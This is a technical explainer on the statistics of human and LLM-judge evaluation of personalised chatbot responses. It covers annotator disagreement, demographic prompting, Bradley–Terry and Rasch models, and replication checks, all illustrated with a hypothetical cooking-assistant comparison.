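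The next table shows why. It gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last column is for instruction-tuned models.

| Group and question | How the group differed from the average annotator | How much the profile moved the models |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

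The models exaggerated one difference, produced a second that did not exist and reversed the third. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping and say that demographic prompting should not replace recruiting people from the groups of interest.

These comparisons use few human ratings, about six per text before the researchers split them by group. The researchers checked their main results with a measure based only on the most common answer. All three tasks were in English, and none involved choosing between chatbot responses.

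More detailed profiles don't seem to solve the problem. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the available attributes on five tasks with five fairly small models. On toxicity, four of the five models agreed more closely with people when given a short profile. Mistral's weighted kappa rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt included LGBTQ status and political affiliation. A profile with all eight attributes was never the best. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile, and adding race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252.

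Even the gain on toxicity is probably somewhat overstated. Eight attributes give 255 possible profiles, and the best of 255 will look good partly by luck. A team filling a gap also couldn't search for the best profile, because it would need ratings from the missing people to know which one worked.

### Do LLMs favour the same groups everywhere?

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, are less worried about bias towards particular groups. They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label texts from four datasets, without giving the models a demographic profile. The models tended to agree more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. The estimated probabilities of agreement with different groups ranged only from 0.46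 to 0.55. How much annotators disagreed with each other predicted whether a model would agree with an annotator much better than the annotator's group did.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both used the same collections of offensiveness and politeness ratings, and both found that LLMs' ratings were closer to those of White annotators. Brown and colleagues put all non-white annotators in one group, which could hide differences between Black and Asian annotators like those in the table above. However, their other datasets show that an LLM's bias towards one group may reverse in a different task. The cooking team therefore can't correct for an LLM's bias by subtracting a figure from a published study.

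Simulating more people also narrows the margin of error without reducing any bias in the LLM's answers. Suppose the team has no older annotators, and simulated ones prefer A 55 per cent of the time when real ones would prefer it 40 per cent of the time. In the post-stratification example, using the simulated answers would raise A's overall win rate from 49.5 to about 54.8 per cent, however many older people the LLM simulated.

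### LLM judges where people disagree

Testing a judge on disputed responses takes many ratings of each. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each response or pair of responses. Their 50 prompts were open-ended requests from real chatbot users, such as "Write a metaphor about time", so several very different responses could be equally good. In total, they collected 18,750 ratings of single responses and 12,500 comparisons of pairs.

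They then compared people's average ratings with scores from LLM judges and from reward models, which developers train to predict which responses people prefer. The correlation dropped substantially on responses that divided annotators, and it also dropped on responses that people rated about equally good. A team comparing two strong personalised systems is likely to encounter both kinds of response.

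Part of the drop would happen with any imperfect judge. Suppose a judge's scores are the sum of true quality, with a variance of 1, and unrelated noise, with a variance of 3. The scores' correlation with true quality is √(1/4) = 0.50. If the team keeps only responses of similar quality, so that the variance of quality falls to 0.25, the correlation drops to √(0.25/3.25) ≈ 0.28, even though the judge's noise hasn't changed. Comparing two halves of the 25 annotators on the same responses would show how much of the drop is specific to models.

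Whatever the cause, the cooking team may find that a judge that agrees well with people across all responses is much less reliable on the close comparisons that decide which system wins.

### What a judge inherits from the people who validated it

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal way to decide whether an LLM can replace human annotators. It needs at least three people, and usually 50 to 100 items. With Ana, Ben and Chloe, it works like this:

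1. Set Ana aside. On each item, check whether the LLM's answer or Ana's agrees better with Ben's and Chloe's. The better match gets a point, and both get one if they tie.
2. Test whether the LLM's share of points is significantly higher than Ana's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the LLM is.
3. Repeat the comparison with Ben set aside, then with Chloe set aside, and correct for running several tests.
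4. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The researchers recommend an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Across their datasets, nearly every LLM passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05, so a team should choose ε before seeing the results.

At least one LLM passed on nine of the ten datasets. None passed on the tenth, in which experts compared two conversations with different chatbots, and which is the closest to the cooking team's problem. The evidence is limited because each item had only about two expert ratings and the researchers tested models from 2024 or earlier.

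Calderon and colleagues also prove that the ideal judge under their test gives the annotators' majority answer when choosing between categories, and their average when giving a numerical rating. So if the annotators in the test are Ana, Ben and Chloe, and all three happen to like terse recipes, the ideal judge will rate terse recipes highly too.

Three people chosen at random can easily favour the less popular system. A judge that copied them perfectly would pass the test and then pick that system, no matter how many items it judged.

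Calderon and colleagues recommend using expert annotators and reporting how closely they agree, since an LLM can pass by outperforming weak annotators. They say subjective tasks need other methods, which treat disagreement as information.

*AltRA-Test* makes it easier to validate an LLM judge against more people, because they don't all have to rate the same items. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one with the LLM's and checks whether agreement falls by more than an acceptable amount. With 100 items and three ratings each, up to 300 people could take part. LLMs passed in about half of the real-data tests, depending mainly on the task. A wider pool makes the judge less dependent on three people's tastes, but the test still favours a judge that preserves what annotators have in common. If older users disagree with everyone else, the team needs to recruit some older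 users and compare the judge with them separately.

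## Separating shared quality from personal taste in the analysis

After collecting the judgements, the cooking team can estimate how much of A's win rate reflects a view that most annotators share and how much reflects the tastes of the particular people it recruited. To do this, it needs a statistical model with a separate term for each.

### Adding annotators to the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model turns pairwise choices into one strength score per system. If the scores are θ_A and θ_B, then

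P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The gap θ_A − θ_B is the log-odds that A beats B, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to its losses. A win rate of 60 per cent gives ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41.

This version ignores who made each choice. To include annotators, the team adds each person's own leaning:

log-odds that annotator r chooses A on item i = (θ_A − θ_B) + (a_rA − a_rB) + b_i

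Here a_rA is how much more annotator r likes A than the average annotator does, a_rB is the same for B, and b_i is how much item i favours A. Ana, Ben and Chloe chose A 60, 70 and 50 per cent of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.41, 0.85 and 0. The shared gap is the average of these, about 0.4. Relative to that average, Ben leans about 0.4 towards A and Chloe about 0.4 away from it.

The shared gap includes any taste that the whole pool has in common, so it isn't an objective measure of quality. If every annotator likes terse recipes, for example, the model counts that preference as shared.

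The team can add group terms in the same way, such as one adjustment per system for each age group. A person's own leaning is then the part of their taste that their groups don't explain, which may be most of it. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of how people label text, attributes much of the variation in labels to individual reactions to certain items, and less to annotators' characteristics or the items alone.

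### Partial pooling

Someone who judges five items may choose A every time by luck, and a model that trusted her answers completely would conclude that she never chooses B. Partial pooling avoids this by pulling each person's or group's estimate towards the overall average, especially when there are few data. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses the standard formula to adjust for how people use a rating scale:

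estimate = ω × own result + (1 − ω) × overall result, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

τ² is the variance of the true differences between people or groups, and V is the sampling variance of this particular result.

Suppose A wins 60 per cent of choices overall, and the true win rates of different groups have a standard deviation of 10 points. Ten older annotators make one choice each and pick A 40 per cent of the time. V is 0.4 × 0.6 / 10 = 0.024, so ω is 0.01 / 0.034 ≈ 0.29 and the estimate for older people is 54 per cent. With 200 older annotators and the same result, ω would be 0.89 and the estimate 42 per cent. (A Bradley–Terry model does this with log-odds, but the principle is the same.)

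Raj's correction, which pulls unusual results towards the average, improved predictions for 71.9 per cent of people and made them worse for 28.1 per cent. The team shouldn't present the 54 per cent above as evidence that older users prefer A, because most of that figure comes from the younger annotators.

### HUMAINE's model with groups and ties

The HUMAINE model by Petrova and colleagues works this way. For each participant, it adds up a given LLM's adjustments for that person's age, ethnic and political groups. If u_i and u_j are these totals for LLMs i and j, then i's advantage is

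η = (θ_i − θ_j) + (u_i − u_j) / √3

To allow for ties, the model needs three probabilities:

P(i wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(j wins) = e^−η / Z, where Z = e^η + e^−η + ν

The parameter ν describes how readily people declare ties on a particular question. Two evenly matched LLMs tie with probability ν / (2 + ν), so a 10 per cent tie rate corresponds to a ν of about 0.22 and a 65 per cent rate to about 3.7. The table shows what happens when i has an advantage of η = 0.2:

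| ν | i wins | Tie | j wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 54% | 10% | 36% |
| 3.7 | 21% | 64% | 14% |

In both rows, i wins about 60 per cent of the comparisons that aren't ties. The model can therefore estimate the same advantage on a question with many ties as on one with few, but it needs more comparisons when ties are common.

Petrova and colleagues start by assuming that groups differ little. Before using any data, they set the expected standard deviation of the adjustments for each attribute to only 1/12, or about 0.08. Partial pooling then increases or reduces this according to the data. To produce the leaderboard, they use the census-weighted scores to calculate each LLM's expected points from playing all 27 others, with one point for a win and half for a tie. They estimate a 95.6 per cent probability that Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best of the 28.

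The model has no term for individual annotators. The 119,890 judgements cover five questions, so they come from about 24,000 conversations, barely more than one per participant. With so few repeat conversations, omitting the term probably does little harm to the ranking. But the lack of repetition also makes it impossible to tell from the data how much of the disagreement between two people of the same age, ethnicity and politics comes from lasting differences in taste.

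### Measuring how far taste leaks into criteria

When the team asks annotators to apply a criterion, their own tastes shouldn't affect the answers. It can measure how far they do in three steps:

1. Before the main task, show annotators about ten pairs of responses without a target user and ask which they would like for themselves. (The four-question design also records personal preferences, but on the same items as the other verdicts.)
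2. In the main task, ask which response better suits the target user.
3. Use regression to test whether annotators choose a response more often when it matches their own taste.

The regression can be as simple as

log-odds that r chooses the detailed response on item i = α + β × match_r + a_r + b_i

where match_r is 1 if the annotator likes detail and 0 if they like brevity. If β is zero, personal taste makes no difference to the verdicts.

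Suppose the target user wants detail. The detailed response wins 70 per cent of the time among annotators who like detail and 54 per cent among those who like brevity. Ignoring the annotator and item terms, β is ln(70/30) − ln(54/46) ≈ 0.69, which means that liking detail doubles an annotator's odds of choosing the detailed response. The overall win rate therefore depends on whom the team recruited:

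| Share of the pool who like detail | Win rate of the detailed response |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 54 = 66.8% |
| 50% | 62.0% |
| 20% | 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 54 = 57.2% |

The regression can't show which figure is right. People who like detail may be too generous to the detailed response, people who like brevity may be too harsh on it, or both may be true. The team should report the two groups' win rates alongside the overall one, so readers can see how much the overall rate depends on the annotator pool.

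Three annotators would be too few to give a useful estimate of the leak. With 30 annotators of each taste, 20 items per person and a standard deviation of 10 points among the true win rates of people with the same taste, the 95 per cent interval for the 16-point gap runs from about 8 to 24 points.

A better design also includes users who want brevity. The next table shows how often annotators might choose the detailed response for each kind of user:

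| | User wants detail | User wants brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who like detail | 70% | 46% |
| Annotators who like brevity | 54% | 30% |

The user's request changes the verdict by 24 points and the annotator's own taste changes it by 16, two-thirds as much. This design also keeps the mix of tastes in the pool from changing the overall result. If half the users want detail and half want brevity, a system that always follows the request wins 62 per cent of comparisons whether 80 or 20 per cent of the pool likes detail. When more annotators like detail, the system wins more often among users who want detail and equally less often among users who want brevity.

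### What repeated items reveal

Repeating items helps the team distinguish taste from noise. An annotator who answers the same item differently the second time probably made a mistake or had no firm view. Consistent disagreement with the majority more likely reflects a different taste.

Choosing against the majority twice on one item isn't enough to show that Ben's taste differs. Even if he agrees with the majority but slips 20 per cent of the time, he will choose against it both times on an average of 4 per cent of items, or two out of 50. The team should look for people who do this repeatedly, especially on the same kind of response.

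There is some evidence on how consistent users are about personalised responses. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared responses to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. With ordinary instructions, they preferred the response with memories 38.7 per cent of the time and the one without 41.9 per cent. Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again:

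| Original answer | Same response preferred again |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Even when judging for themselves, these users changed their answer about a third of the time. If each user has a settled preference on each pair and expresses it with probability p, independently each time, the chance of giving the same answer twice is p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.68 when p is 0.80, so even someone who knew a user's settled preferences perfectly would match only 80 per cent of that user's answers.

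This makes predictions of people's preferences easier to judge. The same study's preference model correctly predicted 72.8 per cent of the pairs in which people rated one answer "much better", compared with 59.6 per cent for an LLM judge. By the same calculation, the ceiling for those pairs is about 85 per cent instead of 100, but that is only a rough guide because it is based on ten people and 46 repeats.

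Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, tested consistency on four text-labelling tasks. Sixteen people labelled 50 items for each task, then labelled them again two weeks later. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed.

| Task | Agreement between two people | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
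| Is its sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does this word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% |

If people differed only through random noise, they would agree with each other about as often as with themselves. Here they disagreed with others 33.3 per cent of the time and with themselves 25.8 per cent, so individuals' own inconsistency could explain roughly three-quarters of the disagreement between people. That share might be quite different for randomly chosen items or for preferences between recipes.

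Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to classify individual items. An item would be subjective if annotators disagreed with each other but each gave the same answer when they saw it again, and ambiguous or difficult if their own answers also changed. To test this, two researchers read the items and labelled them subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The researchers barely agreed on some tasks (their kappas ranged from 0.02 to 0.47), and their final labels had no significant relationship with the annotators' consistency. Abercrombie and colleagues say that the experiments failed to validate the idea. Repeated items can still show how noisy a set of judgements is, but they are a poor basis for deciding that disagreement about a particular recipe is a matter of taste.

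Few researchers collect this information. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 relevant papers among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research, and most of those 56 concerned machine translation. Two of them tested different intervals and found that people became less consistent as the interval grew. Annotators may also remember their answers if they are asked again in the same session, so the team should wait at least several days before asking again if it wants to measure stable taste.

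### When a steady leaning isn't taste

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes splitting the variance in people's answers into "artifact", estimated from contradictions, and "preference", estimated from consistent answers that differ between people. This is a useful start, but the "preference" category can also contain differences in how people understand the question.

In Abercrombie and colleagues' results, the gap between the two kinds of agreement was largest, at 14 points, for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Personal taste should hardly matter in that task. A more likely explanation is that each person had a fairly stable idea of what "follows from" means, but that idea differed from person to person.

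Another dataset for the same task, VariErr, shows similar habits. As *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports, one of its four annotators used "neutral" most often and another used "contradiction" most often. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed where the errors in this dataset came from, using two definitions of an error:

| What counts as an error | Variance between items | Variance between annotators |
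|---|---|---|
| Departing from the consensus label | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Rejecting one's own label and explanation two months later | 0.00 | 1.41 |

The problem seems to be difficult items when the researchers use the consensus as the standard, but the annotators when they use each person's own later view. Four people are too few to estimate the variance between annotators well, but the reversal shows that the split between items and annotators depends on what the researchers count as correct.

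The same ambiguity affects the cooking team's 16-point leak. A person who likes detail might think that a user who asks for it wants the history of the dish, while a person who likes brevity might think the user wants precise steps. Both could be applying the criterion sincerely. To test whether the wording causes the leak, the team can give a random half of the annotators a fuller definition with examples. If the leak falls to 4 points in that half, most of it came from the wording. If it stays at 16, taste is a better explanation, though the team should also check whether people who like detail differ from the others in some other way, such as cooking experience.

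### Ratings and severity

Ratings on a scale need a different model from pairwise choices, because the step from 3 to 4 may not mean as much as the step from 4 to 5. A cumulative link mixed model estimates where the steps fall:

log-odds that the rating is above c = s + a_r + b_i − t_c

Here s is the system's score, a_r is the annotator's generosity, b_i is the item's effect and t_c is the threshold between ratings c and c + 1. If the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.5 and the other terms are zero, the response has a 38 per cent chance of getting a 4 or 5. If the annotator's generosity is 1 instead, the chance rises to 62 per cent.

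Ali and colleagues used a model like this in their comparison of demographic groups, where there were no competing systems for anyone to favour. The cooking team does have competing systems, and should let the gap between them vary from one annotator to another and from one item to another. In the notation of R, a widely used statistics program, that model is

rating ~ system + (1 + system | annotator) + (1 + system | item)

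The word "system" inside the brackets is what allows for annotators who favour A.

Many-facet Rasch models, which come from educational testing, also correct for harsh and lenient annotators. The version in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes ratings of summaries:

ln[ P(rating is c + 1) / P(rating is c) ] = θ_i − ρ_r − δ_d − t_c

θ_i is the quality of summary i, ρ_r is the annotator's severity, δ_d is how hard it is to score well on the quality in question and t_c is again a threshold. If one annotator's severity is 1 higher than another's, the odds of the higher of two neighbouring ratings are lower by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

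Severity can distort a comparison when annotators don't rate both systems equally often. Suppose A and B are equally good, and Ana gives both an average of 2.5 and Chloe gives both 3.5. Ana rates 40 of A's responses and 10 of B's, and Chloe rates 10 of A's and 40 of B's. A's average is then 2.7 and B's is 3.3. A severity term removes this false gap, and so does having each annotator rate both systems on every item they see.

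A single severity score can't describe an annotator who is generous to A and harsh to B. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that researchers in the Rasch tradition require the data to fit the model rather than changing the model to fit the data. An annotator with a leaning will therefore fit poorly. When the team wants to know about taste, this poor fit is a finding to investigate, not a reason to drop the annotator.

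People can differ substantially in how they use a scale. Raj used a reward model to predict the scores from 0 to 100 that 1,394 PRISM participants gave to chatbot responses. Adjusting the predictions to each person's use of the scale reduced the typical error from 25.5 to 23.3 points and the squared error by about 16 per cent. Most of the improvement came from accounting for whether people generally scored high or low. Demographics could not replace this adjustment, because only gender clearly predicted people's general level of scoring, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variation.

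### Reward models that split shared from personal preference

Raj's adjustment could not improve predictions of which response a person would choose, because raising or stretching all of one person's scores doesn't change their order. The predictions were right 68.3 per cent of the time with or without it. To predict choices better, a model has to account for differences in what people value.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, built a reward model that does this. It represents a response y to a prompt x as a long list of numbers, e(x, y), and gives it a score for user u:

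score = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w + δ_u)

V condenses the list into a few features, w contains the weights everyone shares, and δ_u contains user u's departures from those weights. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves only the shared part, so the resulting loss in accuracy measures how much the personal part contributes.

On the Community Alignment data, personal weights contributed nothing measurable. The analysis used 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. The model with personal weights predicted about 67 per cent of unseen choices, compared with 64 per cent for the original reward model, but removing those weights changed its accuracy by only −0.07 percentage points, give or take 0.19. Personal weights did not help even for people with more than 250 comparisons. For new users, learning personal weights from five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared weights alone.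 Personal weights also gave no reliable gain on PRISM, which has far fewer comparisons per person.

The method can find personal tastes when they are strong. Eldagla and colleagues invented 60 users who often wanted opposite things. In one test, the best shared weights predicted 52 per cent of these users' choices, while each user's own weights predicted 91 per cent. When the researchers planted two opposing tastes in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent.

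People's tastes in chatbot responses may still differ. The model failed to predict about a third of the Community Alignment choices. Some of those must be noise, but others could reflect tastes that are weaker than the planted ones or that the model's features don't capture, as Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge. These were also general chat responses, and tastes could matter more when one system is deliberately terse and the other is not.

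The result seems to conflict with that of Orlikowski and colleagues, whose model predicted ratings much better when given each annotator's ID number. This may be partly because they predicted ratings on scales, where some people are harsher than others, and that difference disappears in a pairwise choice.

Large gains from personal reward models need careful checking. LoRe, an earlier method by Bose and co-authors, reached about 98 per cent accuracy with its published code. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code formatted the chosen responses as ordinary text but left brackets and quotation marks around the rejected ones, so the model could identify the chosen response from the punctuation. After they fixed this, accuracy fell to about 59 per cent.

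### What the data must contain

An analysis can separate taste from quality only if the team recorded the necessary data. The table lists what can't be told apart when each piece of data is missing.

| Missing from the data | What the team can't tell apart |
|---|---|
| Annotator identifiers | The same 40% of people choosing B on every item, or a different 40% each time |
| Items that several people judge | An annotator who leans towards A, or one who happened to get items on which A did well |
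| Enough judgements per person | A real leaning, or a run of luck |
| Repeated items | A taste that shows only on certain items, or a slip |
| Each annotator's own taste | A leak of personal taste into the criteria, or a leaning with some other cause |

Researchers can preserve disagreement in their data without recording which annotators disagreed. The model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) learns from the share of annotators who preferred each response. That share is more informative than a majority vote, but it doesn't show whether the same people were in the minority each time.

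Overlap is harder to arrange for personalised responses. If users judge only the responses written for them, a model can predict their choices by learning to recognise which user a response was written for, without learning anything about how tastes differ. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this problem by having all their invented users judge the same responses. Swapping some responses between real users, as suggested for the PREFINE stories, also avoids it.

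The number of judgements needed per person depends on whether people give ratings or make pairwise choices. Raj's adjustment for scale use started to help at five ratings per person. A person's leaning is harder to detect from pairwise choices. If people's true win rates for A have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, partial pooling gives a person's own results a weight of about 18 per cent after 5 choices, 47 per cent after 20 and 81 per cent after 100.

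A team that wants to describe individual tastes therefore needs long sessions. To estimate the overall gap between A and B, the budget is still better spent on more people with shorter sessions. The model can estimate how much leanings vary between people even when its estimate for each person is imprecise.

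## Testing whether the conclusion survives other annotators

Besides modelling how annotators differ, the cooking team has to show whether A would still win if other people had judged. Most ways to check this can use the existing ratings, provided the team recorded who gave each one, but the most convincing way requires new annotators.

### Show the result for each annotator

Suppose five annotators judge the same 100 pairs of recipes, with no ties allowed. They choose A in 72, 68, 55, 47 and 44 per cent of the pairs, for an average of 57.2 per cent.

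The easiest check is to report those five numbers. Three people favour A and two favour B, which the average doesn't show. The spread is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If all five had the same underlying win rate, the standard deviation of their results would typically be about 5 points, but it is 12.4.

Wang and colleagues published results like these when they checked LLM judges against six annotators on three tasks. Averaged over the tasks, each annotator matched the judge 83 to 91 per cent of the time, but one of them matched it on 97 per cent of the records about irrelevant personalisation and only 71 per cent of those about whether personalisation had narrowed the range of useful answers. Each task had 34 records, so some of that difference may be chance, but readers can see it and ask whether this annotator understood the narrowing task differently.

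### Leave one annotator out

Next, the team removes each annotator in turn and recalculates the average:

| Win rate of the annotator left out | Average of the other four |
|---|---|
| 72% | 53.5% |
| 68% | 54.5% |
| 55% | 57.8% |
| 47% | 59.8% |
| 44% | 60.5% |

A wins every time, so its lead doesn't depend on any one person. But this test is fairly easy to pass, because removing one of five people moves the average by only a quarter of that person's distance from it. If the team leaves out the two people who like A most, the average falls to 48.7 per cent and B wins.

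The same check works for preferences. If A's lead disappears when the team removes every prompt from users who want short answers, the result applies only to those users, not to personalisation in general.

### Two intervals for two questions

The team could calculate a 95 per cent interval in two ways. Treating all 500 ratings as independent gives

57.2 ± 1.96 × √(57.2 × 42.8 / 500) = 57.2 ± 4.3, or about 53 to 62 per cent

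Treating each annotator's win rate as one observation gives

57.2 ± 2.78 × 12.4 / √5 = 57.2 ± 15.4, or about 42 to 73 per cent

The narrow interval is roughly right for predicting how these five people would judge another 100 recipes of the same kind, though it may be slightly too narrow because it leaves out differences between recipes. It suggests that they would still favour A on average. As with the three nutritionists, it is the interval to report if nobody else's opinion matters.

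The wide interval shows the uncertainty about what other people, recruited in the same way, would think of these 100 recipes. It includes 50 per cent, so the team can't say which system those people would favour. A true win rate of 64 per cent would fit the data as well as one of 50, so the result doesn't show that A and B are equally good.

A claim about "users" needs at least the wide interval, which is based on the five annotators. The narrow interval treats the ratings as independent and can lead to the opposite conclusion. The corresponding tests give p-values of about 0.27 and 0.001. Neither interval accounts for people of a different kind from the annotators, such as retired cooks if all five annotators are students.

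### Resample whole annotators

The formula for the wide interval assumes equal workloads and a simple average. For studies with ties, uneven workloads or a ranking of several systems, the team can use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data:

1. Draw five annotators at random from the five, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
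2. Draw 100 recipes in the same way, and take the drawn annotators' ratings of them.
3. Recalculate A's win rate.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results is the interval.

The team has to keep each person's ratings together. If it draws 500 ratings separately, it will get close to the narrow interval again. When annotators have judged different recipes, the team can simply skip step 2 and draw each annotator with all their ratings.

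In the example, resampling only the annotators gives 3,125 equally likely results. B wins in 7 per cent of these, and the middle 95 per cent run from 47 to 67 per cent. This interval is narrower than the formula's 42 to 73 because the bootstrap can't draw anyone more extreme than the five people in the data. With so few annotators, the formula is safer. With thirty or more, the two methods should give similar answers.

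Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, tested several resampling methods for comparing two systems with human ratings. They simulated test sets with 1,000 items and five responses per item, and checked which method came closest to the true p-value. Variation between responses to the same item had a large effect on the p-value, and the choice of method mattered most when the two systems were similar. Their simulation drew responses separately for each item, without tracking who gave them. Pandita and colleagues later added annotators' identities to this approach in the multi-level simulations described earlier.

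### Plot the result against the size of the pool

The team can also ask what it would have concluded with fewer people. It calculates A's win rate for every possible group of one, two, three or four annotators:

| Annotators in the group | Possible groups | Lowest win rate for A | Highest win rate for A | Groups in which B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 44.0% | 72.0% | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 45.5% | 70.0% | 2 |
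| 3 | 10 | 48.7% | 65.0% | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 53.5% | 60.5% | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 57.2% | 57.2% | 0 |

On a graph, these ranges always narrow to a point at five annotators, because there is only one group of five. A narrow range at four therefore doesn't show that the result has stabilised. The plot is more useful with a large pool. If a team has 60 annotators and different random groups of 15 still pick different winners, a study of 15 people would have been too small.

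### Removing votes instead of people

A related check is to find the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the winner. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied it to public leaderboards that rank LLMs with the Bradley–Terry model. They estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two LLMs, removed the most influential votes and then recalculated the ranking exactly.

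| Ranking | Votes removed to change the top model | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between responses from two anonymous models, the top two models were both versions of GPT-4. Removing two votes moved the second-placed version into first. In those votes, it had surprisingly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

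These are worst cases, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the winner. The finding mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. Basketball rankings were similarly fragile, since removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top team. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was less fragile because experts judged responses to 80 carefully designed questions. MT-bench also compared only six models, so wider gaps between them could be part of the reason.

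This check can miss dependence on particular people. In the five-annotator example, the team would have to remove 73 votes for A, or 15 per cent of all votes, before B took the lead. By that standard the result is far sturdier than any in the table, yet removing two annotators reverses it. A team with a small pool should therefore remove people as well as votes.

### Repeat the study with a new pool

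All the checks so far reuse the same annotators. To find out what other people think, the team has to ask some.

The team should decide beforehand how many new annotators to recruit and what result would count as confirmation. Suppose it recruits five and hopes that A wins again. If A's true win rate is 57 per cent and people vary as much as the first five did, A will win again about 90 per cent of the time. If people on average have no preference, A will still win 50 per cent of the time, so a second win is only weak evidence. If 7 points is the smallest lead that matters, the team needs about 27 new annotators on the same recipes, according to the variance formula, and it should look at their interval as well as the winner.

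An early example is the evaluation of InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. They both produced the training data and judged the results, so the model might have learned only their tastes. The researchers therefore hired a separate group from the same suppliers who had not taken the screening test or produced any training data.

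The new annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original annotators. They agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for the original group. The researchers also divided annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices made by annotators in the training groups and 69.6 per cent of those made by the group left out.

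This is good evidence that the result extended to similar contractors. The result was also easy to repeat, because people preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues say that broader groups of users, and prompts on which people disagree, need more study.

For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) had 96 people in India and the United States answer 24 safety questions about 990 chatbot conversations, with 40 people judging each conversation. Four months later they repeated the whole study with a second pool of 96 people, 19 of whom had also taken part the first time.

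The published comparison between the two rounds covers only the 19 people who took part in both, so it tests their consistency but not whether the new pool reached the same verdicts. Eleven of the 19 contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many answers each person repeated, but they suggest that a second round might not match the first even with the same people.

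The second round also showed how unreliable a small majority can be. For about a quarter of the conversations, each side had between 15 and 25 of the 40 people. If opinion is split 25 to 15, two separate groups of five will reach the same majority verdict only about 60 per cent of the time.

Newer evidence comes from ReproHum, a project in which laboratories repeat each other's human evaluations. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight repeats of six experiments. The last column shows how many pairs of systems ranked in the same order as in the original study.

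| What annotators judged | Annotators in the repeat | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the original | 120 | 6 of 6, in both repeats |
| Which summaries were the most and least informative | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| How readable questions and answers about stories were | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Which of two summaries was better overall | 4 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
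| How well a rewritten sentence kept its meaning | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Whether scientific definitions contained errors that both annotators noticed | 2 | 1 of 3 |

Scores can change while the order stays the same. On the readability question, the new annotators gave ratings 0.6 to 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale but ranked the systems in the same order. The order did change with the rewritten sentences, where one system fell from first of six (90 out of 100) to last (46).

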